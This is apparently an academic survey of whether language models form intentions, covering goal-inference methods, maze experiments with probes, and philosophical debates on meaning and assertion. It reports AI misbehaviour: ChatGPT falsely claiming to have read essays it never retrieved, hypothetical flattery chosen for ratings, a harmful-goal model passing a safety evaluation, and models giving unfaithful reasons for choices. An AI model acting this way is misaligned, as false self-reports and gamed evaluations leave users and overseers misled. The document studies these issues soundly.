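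In another test, researchers gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana". Asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana but continued if the user had mentioned an apple. The researchers then told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 steered the user toward "monkey" first and moved on to "banana" once the user had said it, so it intended the intermediate step too.

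Another case was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Read literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach the user to make explosives, because it stopped once the user had that knowledge. Ward and colleagues offer two other readings. Like Louis with the pedestrian, GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named it. Or the added sentence may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. On the second reading, they think that informing the user may have been intentional.

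The added sentence guaranteed an outcome, but it also named the explosive. A control prompt could separate these effects. If GPT-4 also refused when the user wrote "I don't know how to make C-4", the name would explain the refusal. The heart attack case needs a control as well, since aspirin is better advice for anyone to give when an ambulance is on the way. Ward and colleagues present single exchanges as demonstrations, but a model that samples its words at random may answer the same prompt differently each time. Anyone using the method to reach a verdict would have to repeat each prompt many times.

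The project manager from the earlier example could try this on her status email. She could keep her request for a short draft and add that the mail system condenses every update to the same length before sending it. If most drafts then mentioned the delay, the model had probably been leaving it out for brevity. She could separately tell the model that nothing in the update will upset this client. If the drafts mentioned the delay after this assurance but not after the note about condensing, the stated reason, "to keep it brief", would look false. Adding the note is a better test than deleting the word "short" because it keeps the instruction in place. If the instruction had merely produced a breezy style that leaves out bad news, the style and the omission would probably both remain after she added the note.

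### Scoring an agent against the best and worst policies

A rival approach needs no list of the agent's values. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, ask how close an agent comes to doing everything it could to bring an outcome about. They calculate the probability of the outcome under the policy most likely to produce it (Pmax), under the policy least likely to produce it (Pmin), and under the agent's actual policy (P). The intention quotient is

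(P − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin)

For example, a car might crash 70% of the time under its actual policy, 90% under the best policy for causing a crash, and 10% under the best policy for avoiding one. The quotient is then (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The denominator, 0.8, is the scope of agency, the difference an agent could make in that situation. When it is small, a high quotient is weak evidence of intention.

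Their test case is a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road, with a parked truck blocking the view. They counted a quotient of at least 0.75 with a scope of at least 0.5 as evidence of intent, and a quotient of 0.25 or less with the same scope as evidence against it. Along the actual route to the collision, the quotient was 0.73 but the scope was only 0.18, because no driver could have done much on that road. So they generated variations in which the road was less slippery, the truck was gone or the pedestrian was more or less careful. Adding 20 variations raised the average quotient to 0.84 and the scope to 0.5, enough to count as evidence of intent.

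They then compared this car with two others. Across the variations, the three cars had quotients of 0.86, 0.53 and 0.14. *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis (2025), explains that he had programmed the first to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance, the second to ignore the pedestrian and the third to drive cautiously, so the quotients ranked them correctly. The second, reckless car stayed between the thresholds even after 100 scenarios, which seems right for an agent that neither seeks nor avoids a collision. But these were hand-built agents with one obvious difference between them, and the thesis notes that a proper validation would compare the quotients with people's judgements.

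The method doesn't require a perfect quotient of 1 because an agent can intend something and still pursue it imperfectly. Cano Córdoba lists three possible reasons: its training ended too early, it has competing goals, or it was trained in a world slightly different from the real one. He also proposes a measure of commitment, which is hard to locate in a model's activations, as earlier sections explained. An agent is committed to an outcome if, from some point on, its quotient stays high for as long as the outcome remains possible but not yet certain. This measure captures persistence but not resistance to reconsidering.

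In the flattery example, flattery makes both the rating and the inaccuracy certain, and the plain answer prevents both. The flattering model therefore has a quotient of 1 for each, with full scope, even though it intended only the rating. Variations can help if some separate the two outcomes. For a user who always gives top marks, the model would choose the plain answer and its quotient for inaccuracy would drop to 0, but the observer has to know to include that user.

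The calculation also requires a complete model of the environment, with a probability for everything that could happen next. The single street in the car example had about 120,000 possible states. Nobody has such a model of a conversation, so the guarantee test is much easier to run on chat models.

### How well a goal predicts the choices

Other researchers measure goal-directedness, the degree to which a system's behaviour is aimed at something. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Matt MacDermott and colleagues start with a candidate goal, expressed as a utility function that assigns a value to each outcome. They then consider imaginary agents that pursue this goal with varying reliability, choosing better actions more often than worse ones, and find the agent that best predicts the system's choices. The system's goal-directedness score depends on how much better this prediction is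 than one that treats every action as equally likely.

If a mouse repeatedly reaches a fork with cheese on one side and always turns toward the cheese, the goal of getting cheese improves the prediction by one bit per choice, the most possible with two options. If it turns that way nine times in ten, the improvement is about half a bit. If it turns each way equally often, the improvement is zero. When researchers have no candidate goal in mind, they can search for the utility function that best predicts the behavior.

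Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They imagine a maze without cheese, where every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse searching for it looks the same as one wandering at random. They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how the observer models the situation.

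These cases are less damaging than they sound. The mouse in the empty maze scores zero because its choices cannot affect whether it gets cheese, so they provide no evidence about whether it wants any. The intention quotient shows this, since the scope of agency is also zero. The score would mislead only someone who took it to mean that the mouse has no interest in cheese.

Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. The mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, protein, or an end to its hunger, and it may want it now or want to secure it for later. Any of these goals would produce the same run through the maze. An observer can rule some out by swapping the cheese for another food or feeding the mouse first. But each test checks only the distinctions that someone has thought of, and goals can always differ in some further detail.

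Rajcic and Søgaard add a practical difficulty. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. A mouse that turns away may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. The calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions, so observers have to simplify, and the simplifications affect which goals they find. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system. That seems right, but we can still compare models by testing how well they predict what the mouse does after the experimenter moves the cheese.

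### When several goals fit

The same problem affects the flattery example. A second model might have the values reversed, so that misleading the user is worth 10 and a high rating costs 2. It would also choose flattery, for the same total of 8. An observer who saw only the flattery could not tell whether the model was seeking approval or trying to deceive. Guaranteeing the high rating would distinguish the two models. The first would switch to a plain answer, while the second would still flatter, because flattery would give it 8 and a plain answer −2.

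The inferred intention also depends on which alternative the observer compares with the model's output. Suppose that flattery also prolongs the conversation, which is worth 4 and brings flattery's total to 12, and that the alternative is a plain answer worth 0. If only the rating were guaranteed, the plain answer would be worth 10, which is still less than 12. If only the longer conversation were guaranteed, it would be worth 4. Guaranteeing both would raise it to 14, making it at least as good as flattery, so the model intended both.

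The observer could instead compare flattery with asking a follow-up question, which would prolong the conversation just as much but wouldn't earn the rating. The question is worth 4, or 14 if the rating is guaranteed. Guaranteeing the rating is now enough by itself, so the longer conversation is not intended. Both verdicts make sense, because the model chose flattery over a plain answer for the rating and the conversation, but over a question for the rating alone. Anyone who asks why a model wrote something should therefore say what it might have written instead.

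Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning study a general version of this problem, in which they infer the rewards an agent is pursuing from its behaviour. In principle, an observer who can design new situations at will can identify an agent's goal, but only if the agent pursues it optimally, sees everything relevant and adapts perfectly to each new situation. Language models don't meet these conditions, and their failures are a problem for any method that infers goals from what an agent achieves.

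### Lack of ability, and a language model in a maze

An agent that never reaches the cheese in a maze may not be pursuing it, or may be unable to solve the maze. To separate these explanations, Tom Everitt and colleagues first measure what a language model can do on the parts of a task. They then work out how well it could do on the whole task if it fully used those abilities, and compare this with its actual performance. They found that goal-directedness measured this way is distinct from performance and fairly consistent across tasks.

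Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural and internal evidence in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a square grid and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and from fully open to maze-like. They generated 10 grids for each of the 30 combinations of size and wall density, ran the model 10 times on each grid, and counted how often its moves lay on a shortest path.

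Every move was optimal on open grids, but only 67% were on the most maze-like ones. Accuracy fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. So the model responded to the structure of the task rather than accidental features of the layout.

The researchers then added objects that looked like goals. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and then reached the goal. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from text about games that keys are worth collecting, and that this association competed with its instructions. We can't tell from behaviour alone whether the key had become a second goal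 or was only a distraction.

To look for faulty beliefs behind the model's mistakes, the researchers trained a probe to predict what was in each square from the model's activations. The probe was right about 70% to 76% of the time. The decoded maps usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but often missed walls. The model's moves were optimal on these maps 82.5% of the time. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded one. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal could therefore be sensible moves by a model with a wrong idea of where things were.

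The numbers don't fully establish this. Some matches will be coincidences, because on an open grid as many as two of the four directions can be optimal. The decoded maps also predicted the model's moves slightly less well overall than the real grid did, perhaps because the decoding forced a blurry location into a single square. Most importantly, the researchers could change the model's moves only by replacing activations in every layer at once, at the tokens describing the grid or just before the move. Replacing them in one layer, at tokens like those from which they had read the maps, had no effect. As with some of the probes for rhymes, the maps may show information that the model did not use.

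Arghal and colleagues also tried to read upcoming moves from the activations. Their decoder predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model wrote its reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, which is low but far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. So the activations contain some trace of a plan several steps long, and the immediate choice seems to replace it as the model reasons.

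### Whether behaviour or internal evidence should come first

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers distinguishes behavioural interpretability, which studies a system's inputs and outputs, from mechanistic interpretability, which studies what happens in between. In his own programme, researchers look inside the system for attitudes such as beliefs and desires. Friedman and Duede object that researchers can't identify such attitudes from internal evidence until they know how the system behaves in many settings.

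A probe that detects when a model treats a claim as true could be detecting either belief or acceptance. A lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent without believing it, and either attitude would guide what she does. Philosophers separate the two by changing the circumstances. A belief should respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while an acceptance varies with what is practically at stake. Internal signs of an aim are ambiguous in the same way. A state that is active whenever a model leaves out bad news might represent the aim of keeping a client calm or of imitating a polite writer, and researchers would need varied cases to tell which.

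Friedman and Duede draw a parallel with research on weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings through an electric field and adjust it when another fish's field interferes. Scientists had mapped this response using signals that covered the whole fish. By watching the fish hunt, they learned that such signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce small local ones. This observation led them to test local signals in the laboratory, where they discovered a filtering mechanism inside the fish they would otherwise have missed.

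They also question Williams's doubts about commitment in the rhyming couplet, where two endings were active at once. They reply that people who have settled on a plan often keep a fallback available and let it influence how they carry out the plan. This is a fair point about the features being active together, but a fallback is for when the plan fails, so it doesn't explain why random sampling would sometimes produce the alternative when nothing had gone wrong with the original. A behavioural experiment that blocked the planned word halfway through the line would be informative.

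They recommend varying a model's instructions, prompts, tools and conversation history, and using severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. Putting the coin in front of the CoinRun agent comes close to such a test. An agent that wanted only to reach the end of the level would almost certainly run on, so stopping at the coin is strong evidence that the agent wanted it. Finishing an ordinary level doesn't show which of the two the agent wanted, because the coin is at the end.

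Two different goals can both fit a model's behaviour in every test run so far. Arghal and colleagues point out that a model with a harmful goal could pass a safety evaluation because passing serves that goal. More tests would help only if the harmful goal made the model behave differently in at least one of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, argues that safety-critical uses require understanding a model's mechanism as well as analysing its behaviour.

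Friedman and Duede could answer that many practical questions don't require a choice between such goals. They cite an experiment in which models changed their stated views on moral and political questions, and their related choices, after reading about or debating the topic. People deploying a model can act on that finding without deciding whether the model has beliefs. Friedman and Duede also say that internal methods are still useful, so their disagreement with Chalmers is mainly about which evidence should take priority.

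The difference between goals does matter in a case from Cano Córdoba's thesis. A self-driving car misreads speed limit signs of 30 as 80 and speeds up to 80 in slow zones. The car is speeding on purpose according to its intention quotient, though it is trying to obey the limit. He defends the score by arguing that this car is as dangerous to other people on the road as one designed to speed. That may be enough to decide whether to take the car off the road, but an engineer repairing it needs to know whether to fix its goal or its reading of signs. She might find out by putting up a sign for 50, or by inspecting what the car registers when it passes a 30.

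The manager with the status email is in the engineer's position, because she asked why the model left out the delay and not only whether it will do so again. Having the model redraft the email under different guarantees can show whether it was more likely aiming to be brief or to keep the client calm. But the model could have left out the delay for one reason in most of the new drafts and for another in the draft she received. She would need evidence about the computation that produced her draft to know the reason for that omission.

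## Whether these states count as intentions, and whose they are

Suppose researchers had recorded the model's activations while it wrote the status email, and had found a state that made it save words and leave out the delay. Some philosophers would still deny that the model intended anything, while others would have credited it with intentions before seeing this evidence. People who agree that there was an intention can also disagree about whether it belonged to the network, the assistant character, the developer or the manager who typed the request.

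Much of the debate concerns communicative intentions, the kind needed to tell someone something. Grice pointed out that telling people something differs from merely getting them to believe it. If the manager leaves the test schedule on a table where the client will see it, the client may learn about the delay, but the manager hasn't told the client about it. To do that, she has to intend the client to believe it partly because the client recognises that intention.

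### Whether the words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue as follows:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produced them had suitable intentions.
2. Language models have no such intentions.
3. Therefore, the outputs of language models have no meaning.

To support the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a sports bat, and everyone else can see this and assumes she means that kind. Most people would still judge that she said something false, so her intention seems to determine which kind of bat she was talking about. The point extends to other words, because nothing in a sound or a mark ties it to one language. For example, "There is something in the boot"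 is about footwear in Canada and may be about a car in Britain.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think an implicit intention is enough, so speakers don't have to think about conventions whenever they talk. They describe an implicit intention as a connection between an internal representation and behaviour. For example, if Sita's thought about the animal leads her to say "bat", she means the animal.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models fail even this test. They say that a model receives "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind the text is about, and that training teaches it only which tokens tend to follow which. But the first claim holds only where text enters the network. Attention then brings in the earlier words, so "bat" can have different activations in a text about caves and a text about baseball. If that difference affects what the model writes next, the model has something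 like Sita's connection. They also say that lists of numbers can be interpreted in endless ways, but so can the firing of nerve cells in Sita's brain.

Another argument is about a community that writes exactly the same texts as English speakers but means something different by them. A model trained on that community's texts would be identical to one trained on English speakers' texts, so, the argument goes, its outputs can't be sensitive to meaning. But the thought experiment simply stipulates that the texts are the same. If people used "bat" for tables, they would write about bats with four legs. What people mean affects what they write, and a model can learn from the difference.

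Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reject the first premise. In their view, social conventions give a sentence its meaning, whether or not the system that produces it has a mind. They discuss the writer Amanda Guinzburg, who asked ChatGPT in 2025 to help her choose among her essays. It praised pieces that it had not retrieved. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it replied, "I am actually reading them—every word." Anyone who calls that reply false takes its words in their ordinary meaning. Stone and Stojnić leave open whether ChatGPT itself meant anything by them. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, also treats the question about words separately from the one about minds.

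Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that Guinzburg supplied the meaning herself. If an ant crawling through sand happened to trace a sentence, a passer-by could read it while knowing that the ant had said nothing. They call this ersatz meaning, and they think it explains how people can learn from outputs that, strictly speaking, mean nothing. Mallory (2023) has a similar view in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, that the outputs have meaning only within a kind of make-believe.

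The manager doesn't have to decide whether "to keep it brief" has a meaning of its own or one that she gives it. Either way, she can ask whether the model would have given a different explanation if a different aim had guided the draft. A fuel gauge is useful because its reading changes with the fuel level, although the gauge doesn't mean anything by it. A report can likewise be grounded without any communicative intention behind it.

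### Whether the model is telling anyone anything

Words can have a meaning without anyone asserting them, as when an actor speaks a line. Asserting is a speech act, something a person does in speaking, like asking or promising. Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026), argues that models can't do any of these things:

1. Nothing can learn what causes what from statistics alone.
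2. Standard language models have only statistics to learn from, so they don't understand causes.
3. Understanding beliefs and intentions involves understanding what they cause.
4. A speaker who performs a speech act must have an intention about the listener's mental states, including the listener's recognition of that intention.
5. Therefore, language models can't perform speech acts.

The first premise comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Tiehen illustrates it with church records from Murcia, Spain, where the probability of rain on a given day was 71% higher if the local church had prayed for it in the previous month. Prayer might bring rain, or drought might make people pray and also tend to end in rain. The correlation fits both explanations, so a learner needs some causal assumptions to choose between them.

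Tiehen takes no position on whether models have other intentions. If he is right, a model might aim to be brief and still be unable to tell the manager that, because it would have no concept of her beliefs.

The obvious objection to Tiehen's argument is that models do well on tests of theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. By 2023, GPT-4 matched six-year-olds on stories about characters with false beliefs. In another study, it correctly answered 93% of questions involving six layers of mental states, compared with 82% for human adults. Tiehen concedes that such results would "demolish" his argument if taken at face value, but he replies that models have learned how words such as "belief" and "desire" go together without understanding the states they refer to.

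That reply relies on the claim that models can't understand causes, which is doubtful. Unlike a table of rainfall figures, much text states causes outright, so a reader can learn from it that drought makes people pray. Many models can also intervene. A coding agent can change a line, run the program again and see whether the error has gone, which is the kind of intervention that Pearl thinks observation can't replace. In the test described earlier, GPT-4 got a user to say "monkey" because the user would say "banana" only afterwards. It acted on information about what would make a listener respond, though this doesn't show that it had a concept of belief.

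The fourth premise may set a standard that people don't meet either. Two-year-olds tell their parents things, although most children fail the standard false-belief tests until they are about four. A witness who knows that nobody in court will believe her can still testify that the light was red, without intending to convince anyone. Hattiangadi and Schoubye avoid part of this problem by requiring only implicit intentions, which young children can have, but a lower standard is easier for a model to meet. Excluding models on these grounds requires a standard that toddlers meet and models don't, and neither argument clearly provides one.

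Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, use different conditions. To assert something, an entity must produce outputs whose function is to describe, and, because assertion is a social practice with norms, those it deals with must be able to sanction it. Models that have only been pretrained fail the first condition. Models that developers have trained further for correctness may meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn think they fail the second. A colleague who gives false reasons loses people's trust and suffers for it. Users can stop trusting a model too, but a model that starts every conversation afresh loses nothing as a result. An assistant that kept a record of complaints and had to win back its users' trust would be a harder case.

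Some philosophers take intermediate positions. Iwan Williams, who compared models' internal states with five marks of intention, and Tim Bayne call chatbots "proto-assertors" in *Chatting with Bots* (2024), meaning that they come close to asserting things without fully doing so. Neri Marsili argues that machine utterances fit different conceptions of assertion to different degrees. He thinks this explains why people feel both that chatbots assert things and that they don't.

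A model that can't assert anything could still have intended to leave out the delay. Cats don't assert anything, but a cat stalking a bird presumably intends to catch it. Whether the model can assert matters more for the reply it gave afterwards. If it can't, "to keep it brief" isn't testimony the manager can accept on trust, as she might a colleague's word. She would have to treat it as an instrument reading and find out how reliable the instrument is.

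### From answering questions to having intentions

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the opposite extreme. They think the best starting point is what anyone can observe when using ChatGPT:

1. ChatGPT answers questions.
2. Anything that answers questions performs actions.
3. Anything that performs actions has intentions, which set the goals of those actions.
4. Therefore, ChatGPT has intentions.

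Cappelen and Dever use similar steps to argue that ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs and reasoning, and so a whole mind. They present these steps as evidence rather than definitions. An action is strong evidence of an intention, but other evidence could outweigh it.

Someone might accept that ChatGPT answers questions but draw no further conclusion, such as that it knows things. Cappelen and Dever reply that teachers find out what students know from their answers, and that it would be special pleading to exempt ChatGPT without a reason. Guinzburg's conversation suggests a reason. ChatGPT discussed her essays at length, so from simple observation she could easily have concluded, wrongly, that it was reading them. Cappelen and Dever could point out that people bluff too. But a person who bluffs about an unread essay has a motive, such as avoiding embarrassment, and whether ChatGPT had any motive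 is the point in dispute.

The conclusion is also too general to answer the manager's question. If writing the email was an action, the model had some intention in writing it. It doesn't follow that the model intended to leave out the delay, or that it did so for brevity.

Goldstein and Levinstein apply a stricter standard and reach a more tentative conclusion. They look for internal representations and stable dispositions to act, on the grounds that nearly every theory of belief and desire involves some combination of these. They are fairly confident about representations. One of their examples is a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%.

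They are less sure about dispositions to act. Coding agents divide a task into smaller goals, test their work and try again when a plan fails, and this behaviour is easy to describe in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. But a user sets the agent's goal, the agent usually remembers nothing from earlier sessions, and its behaviour reflects a mixture of pretraining, later training and instructions with no clear order of priority. The point about users seems weak, because an employee who shortens a report at her boss's request still intends to shorten it.

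Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious problem. A small change in the wording of a request can make a model behave very differently, which one would not expect of an agent with a settled goal. They suggest two possible answers. Each conversation might involve a separate agent, so that the agent playing chess in one has no interest in the poem written in another. Or a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the outputs, in which case some of them would be lies.

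These answers explain the email differently. If each conversation has its own agent, brevity could have been a genuine aim in this one even if the model showed no sign of it elsewhere. If the model always aims to please, brevity was at most a means to that end, and "to keep it brief" left out the main reason. Researchers could test the two explanations by pairing the model with a user who asks for short drafts but praises long ones. A model that aimed to please would soon start writing longer drafts.

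### Intentions as patterns in behaviour

The philosopher Keith Frankish divides theories of belief and desire into deep and shallow ones. Deep theories treat beliefs and desires as internal states that cause behaviour, while shallow theories treat them as patterns in how the whole system tends to respond, rather like character traits. Changing a model's activations at a line break tests for an intention in the deep sense. Tests that guarantee an outcome and check whether the model's behaviour changes suit the shallow sense better.

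Frankish starts from the shallow theory of Daniel Dennett, who described three ways of predicting what something will do. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle take the physical stance and calculate what its circuits will do. She could take the design stance and assume it will do what its designers built it to do. Or she could take the intentional stance, supposing that the computer wants to win and sees that her queen is exposed, and ask what would be rational for it to do next. Dennett held that if the intentional stance reliably predicts a great deal that the other two can't feasibly predict, the computer really does have those beliefs and desires, even if nothing inside it explicitly represents them.

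Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, applied this to ChatGPT by asking it about the novelist Balzac. It told him that Balzac had married in Berdychiv, Ukraine. It also said that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that a fan who wanted to see where he married should go there. Frankish argues that the only practical way to predict these answers was to credit ChatGPT with a belief about where Balzac married.

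Frankish finds desires more puzzling. People speak because they want to inform, warn or persuade someone, and they have such wants because they are social creatures who depend on one another. A language model has no needs, so he sees no reason to think it wants to inform anyone. Yet it is hard to make sense of something that speaks without wanting anything. He proposes that the model wants to play what he calls the chat game, in which a player has to produce responses that would count as cooperative in a human conversation. A chess computer similarly wants only to play chess. Frankish concludes that models are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning they have many beliefs but only one basic desire.

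On this view, the model could still have aimed at brevity, because instructions adjust the rules of the game and the manager's request made a short draft a good move. But if the model had replied that it wanted to spare the client worry for the client's own sake, that would have been false, even if it fitted the draft well.

The chat game explains less now that models do more than chat. Frankish credits people with richer desires because their speech is connected with a great deal of other behaviour. Agents edit files and run programs, so by the same reasoning, a model that spends hours repairing a program may want the program to work. Its lack of needs doesn't seem to rule this out, because Frankish credits the chess computer, which has no needs either, with a desire. He could say that repairing programs is just part of a bigger game. But if any job can count as a game, we can no longer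 tell which desires the model lacks by calling its job a game.

Realists, who hold deep theories, object that a pattern in behaviour isn't enough for an intention. The manager's tests might all indicate that the model was aiming at brevity, even though its activations contained no state representing brevity, only hundreds of separate habits that each shortened the text a little. Dennett could still say that the model wanted to be brief, but a realist would deny it. They could agree about everything that happened in the network and everything the model would do, so no experiment would settle their disagreement.

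There may be no yes-or-no answer to whether these states count as intentions. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that whether models take part in linguistic practice depends on the framework one uses. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the possibility that models differ so much from familiar minds that no fact determines how our concepts apply to them, in which case we might do better to revise the concepts. Some explanations of the email would still be better than others, because even if a state is a borderline case of an intention, whether it caused the omission is a matter of fact.

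### Who would have the intention

"The model" can refer to several things. Frankish mentions GPT-4 as an abstract type, a copy of it running on a server, and the short-lived activity of that copy in one conversation. He rejects the first because abstract things don't cause anything, and sees a case for the third. The intention could also belong to the people who built or used the system, or to characters who exist only in the text.

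#### A simulated author

In 2022, the computer scientist Jacob Andreas argued that a language model can infer what the author of a text is like. The next word of a product review is easier to predict if the model has inferred whether the reviewer is annoyed. The model can then represent that annoyance, and the representation shapes what it writes next, much as a real reviewer's intentions would. One of Andreas's examples was a network trained on reviews, in which a single unit tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. By fixing that unit's value, researchers could make the network write praise or complaints.

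The inferred author need not exist. The network might infer from the manager's notes and request a tactful colleague who prefers not to put bad news in writing. That colleague's imagined intention could then cause the omission, even though the network itself had no wish to be tactful. This would differ from a mere statistical habit, because changing the representation of the author would change many features of the draft at once.

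#### A role

Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a chatbot plays a role, and that people can describe the role in terms of beliefs and aims without attributing them to the network. They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object at the start and answers questions about it, but a chatbot may say that it has thought of an object without having settled on one. If the user gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names something that fits its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits. At each point, the conversation is compatible with several characters who have different objects in mind, and the model has not settled on which of them it is playing.

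Human actors have intentions of their own, such as giving a good performance. Shanahan holds that a chatbot has no such intentions behind its role. But later training makes the assistant character far more persistent than a part in a play, and an agent in that role can send a real email. If one stable set of aims guides everything the system does, it is hard to say what a "real" intention would add. The role-play view is more convincing when the role changes easily, as when a few lines from a user get a polite assistant to play a pirate.

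#### Developers and users

A fuel warning light gets its meaning from the car's designers, who built it to indicate that the tank is nearly empty. Similarly, a model's outputs might get their meaning from designers who intended people to read them as answers in English. This could explain why the words mean what they do, but it does less to explain why the model chose those particular words. No developer had this client or this delay in mind. At most, developers intended drafts to be short, or rewarded cheerful ones without considering what the model would leave out.

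The people who wrote the training data don't supply the intention either. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* keeps the meaning Carson gave it, because the machine preserves her text. But a model usually composes new sentences, so there is no earlier intention behind the whole sentence for it to preserve.

Butlin and Viebahn point out that people can use AI systems to generate proxy assertions, which are made on a human's behalf. If the manager sends the draft under her name, the client could hold her to what it says. But if she hadn't noticed that the delay was missing, she didn't intend to leave it out. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that treating chatbots as proxies leaves nobody responsible for some of their speech acts. In his view, responsibility seems to fit the chatbot best, so we have to conclude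 either that chatbots don't speak or that we need a broader notion of responsibility.

#### A villain's threat

Suppose a novelist asks an assistant for a scene in which a gangster threatens a shopkeeper. The model writes, "Pay by Friday, or the shop burns," and the novelist asks, "Why Friday?" The right answer depends on whose intention she is asking about.

| Possible owner | Explanation of "by Friday" | What might change the line |
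|---|---|---|
| The gangster | He wants to frighten the shopkeeper into paying quickly | The shopkeeper has already paid |
| The simulated author | A deadline creates suspense | The scene is for a comedy |
| The assistant character | The user asked for a threat, and a deadline makes it convincing | The user plans to send the threat to a real shopkeeper |
| The novelist | None, because she asked for a threat but hadn't thought of a day | A request that names another day |
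| The developer | None for this line, only a general aim that the model should write good fiction | Different training |

If an assistant writes a gangster's threat to a shopkeeper for a novelist, "I wanted to frighten him" would be true of the gangster and false of the assistant. Someone who confused the two might conclude that the assistant was dangerous for doing what the novelist asked. The opposite mistake is also possible. If the user says that the shopkeeper is a real neighbour who will receive the message tonight, and the model keeps improving the threat, the fact that only a character is speaking is no longer much of an excuse.

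Several of the explanations can be true together. As with Anscombe's man at the pump, each step serves the next. The gangster's threat helps the author build suspense, and the suspense helps the assistant satisfy the novelist. But the man at the pump has every intention in his chain, whereas here each step's intention has a different owner, so the gangster is not threatening the shopkeeper in order to please a novelist.

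It is harder to tell whose intention is behind an email than when a model plays a gangster. "To keep it brief" could be the assistant's reason for not mentioning the delay, or the reason of a busy colleague whose style the network was simulating. Researchers could look for a state that represents the assistant's aims and check whether it stays active while the model writes in someone else's voice. If they then changed that state and the colleague's email stayed the same, the assistant's aims were probably not controlling it.

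### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Experiments can test several premises of these arguments. Researchers can check whether a model's activations separate the two kinds of bat, and whether that difference affects its next words. They can test Tiehen's claim about causes by giving a model an invented machine that no text describes and letting it press the buttons. If the model could then predict the effects of combinations it had never tried, the claim would look much weaker. Researchers could also reword an agent's instructions many times to see how stable its goals are, which is the evidence that Goldstein and Levinstein say is missing.

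Other premises are partly decisions about how to use a word. Recordings of a network's activations can't show whether a sentence needs an intention behind it to have a meaning, whether only those who can be sanctioned can assert things, or whether a pattern in behaviour is enough for an intention when no single state produces it. People can still give reasons for choosing one definition over another, such as whether it counts toddlers as speakers.

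On Bratman's account, an intention has to settle and guide what the agent does, so a pattern with no state behind it doesn't count. The account doesn't require biological needs or the ability to assert anything, so a model could meet it even if Frankish is right about needs and Butlin and Viebahn are right about assertion. A simulated author's aim is harder to classify, because a state in the network could guide the draft while representing what somebody else would want. Whether that state is the model's own intention depends partly on what counts as the agent and partly on whether the state still guides the model when it stops writing as that author.

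## How a model answers when asked why, and how often the answer is true

When the manager asks why the status email leaves out the delay, the model writes its reply from a transcript that now includes the draft. Its answer, "To keep it brief," is a grounded report only if the model drew on the activations that led to the omission, and the manager can't tell from the wording whether it did.

### Whether the reply reuses the original computation

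Testing whether a model's stated reason is true requires a decision whose cause is already known. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) created such decisions by giving four small open models multiple-choice questions, along with a sentence saying that a domain expert had settled on a particular option, which was always wrong. In three of the models, the sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Eftekharizadeh then asked the models why they had chosen it, ending the prompt with "Because". Three of the four models gave the expert as the reason in 1.8% of cases or fewer, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

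The models may have written these reasons without using any stored information about the expert, or they may have used that information without mentioning it. Eftekharizadeh examined the models' activations to find out. In one model, a pattern in the activations predicted almost perfectly which option the expert had named. Editing the activations along this pattern during the explanation changed the model's next-word predictions more than editing along a random pattern did. But editing along a pattern fitted to scrambled labels, which held no information about the expert, produced 61% to 76% as much change, so most of the effect came from the method of finding and editing patterns.

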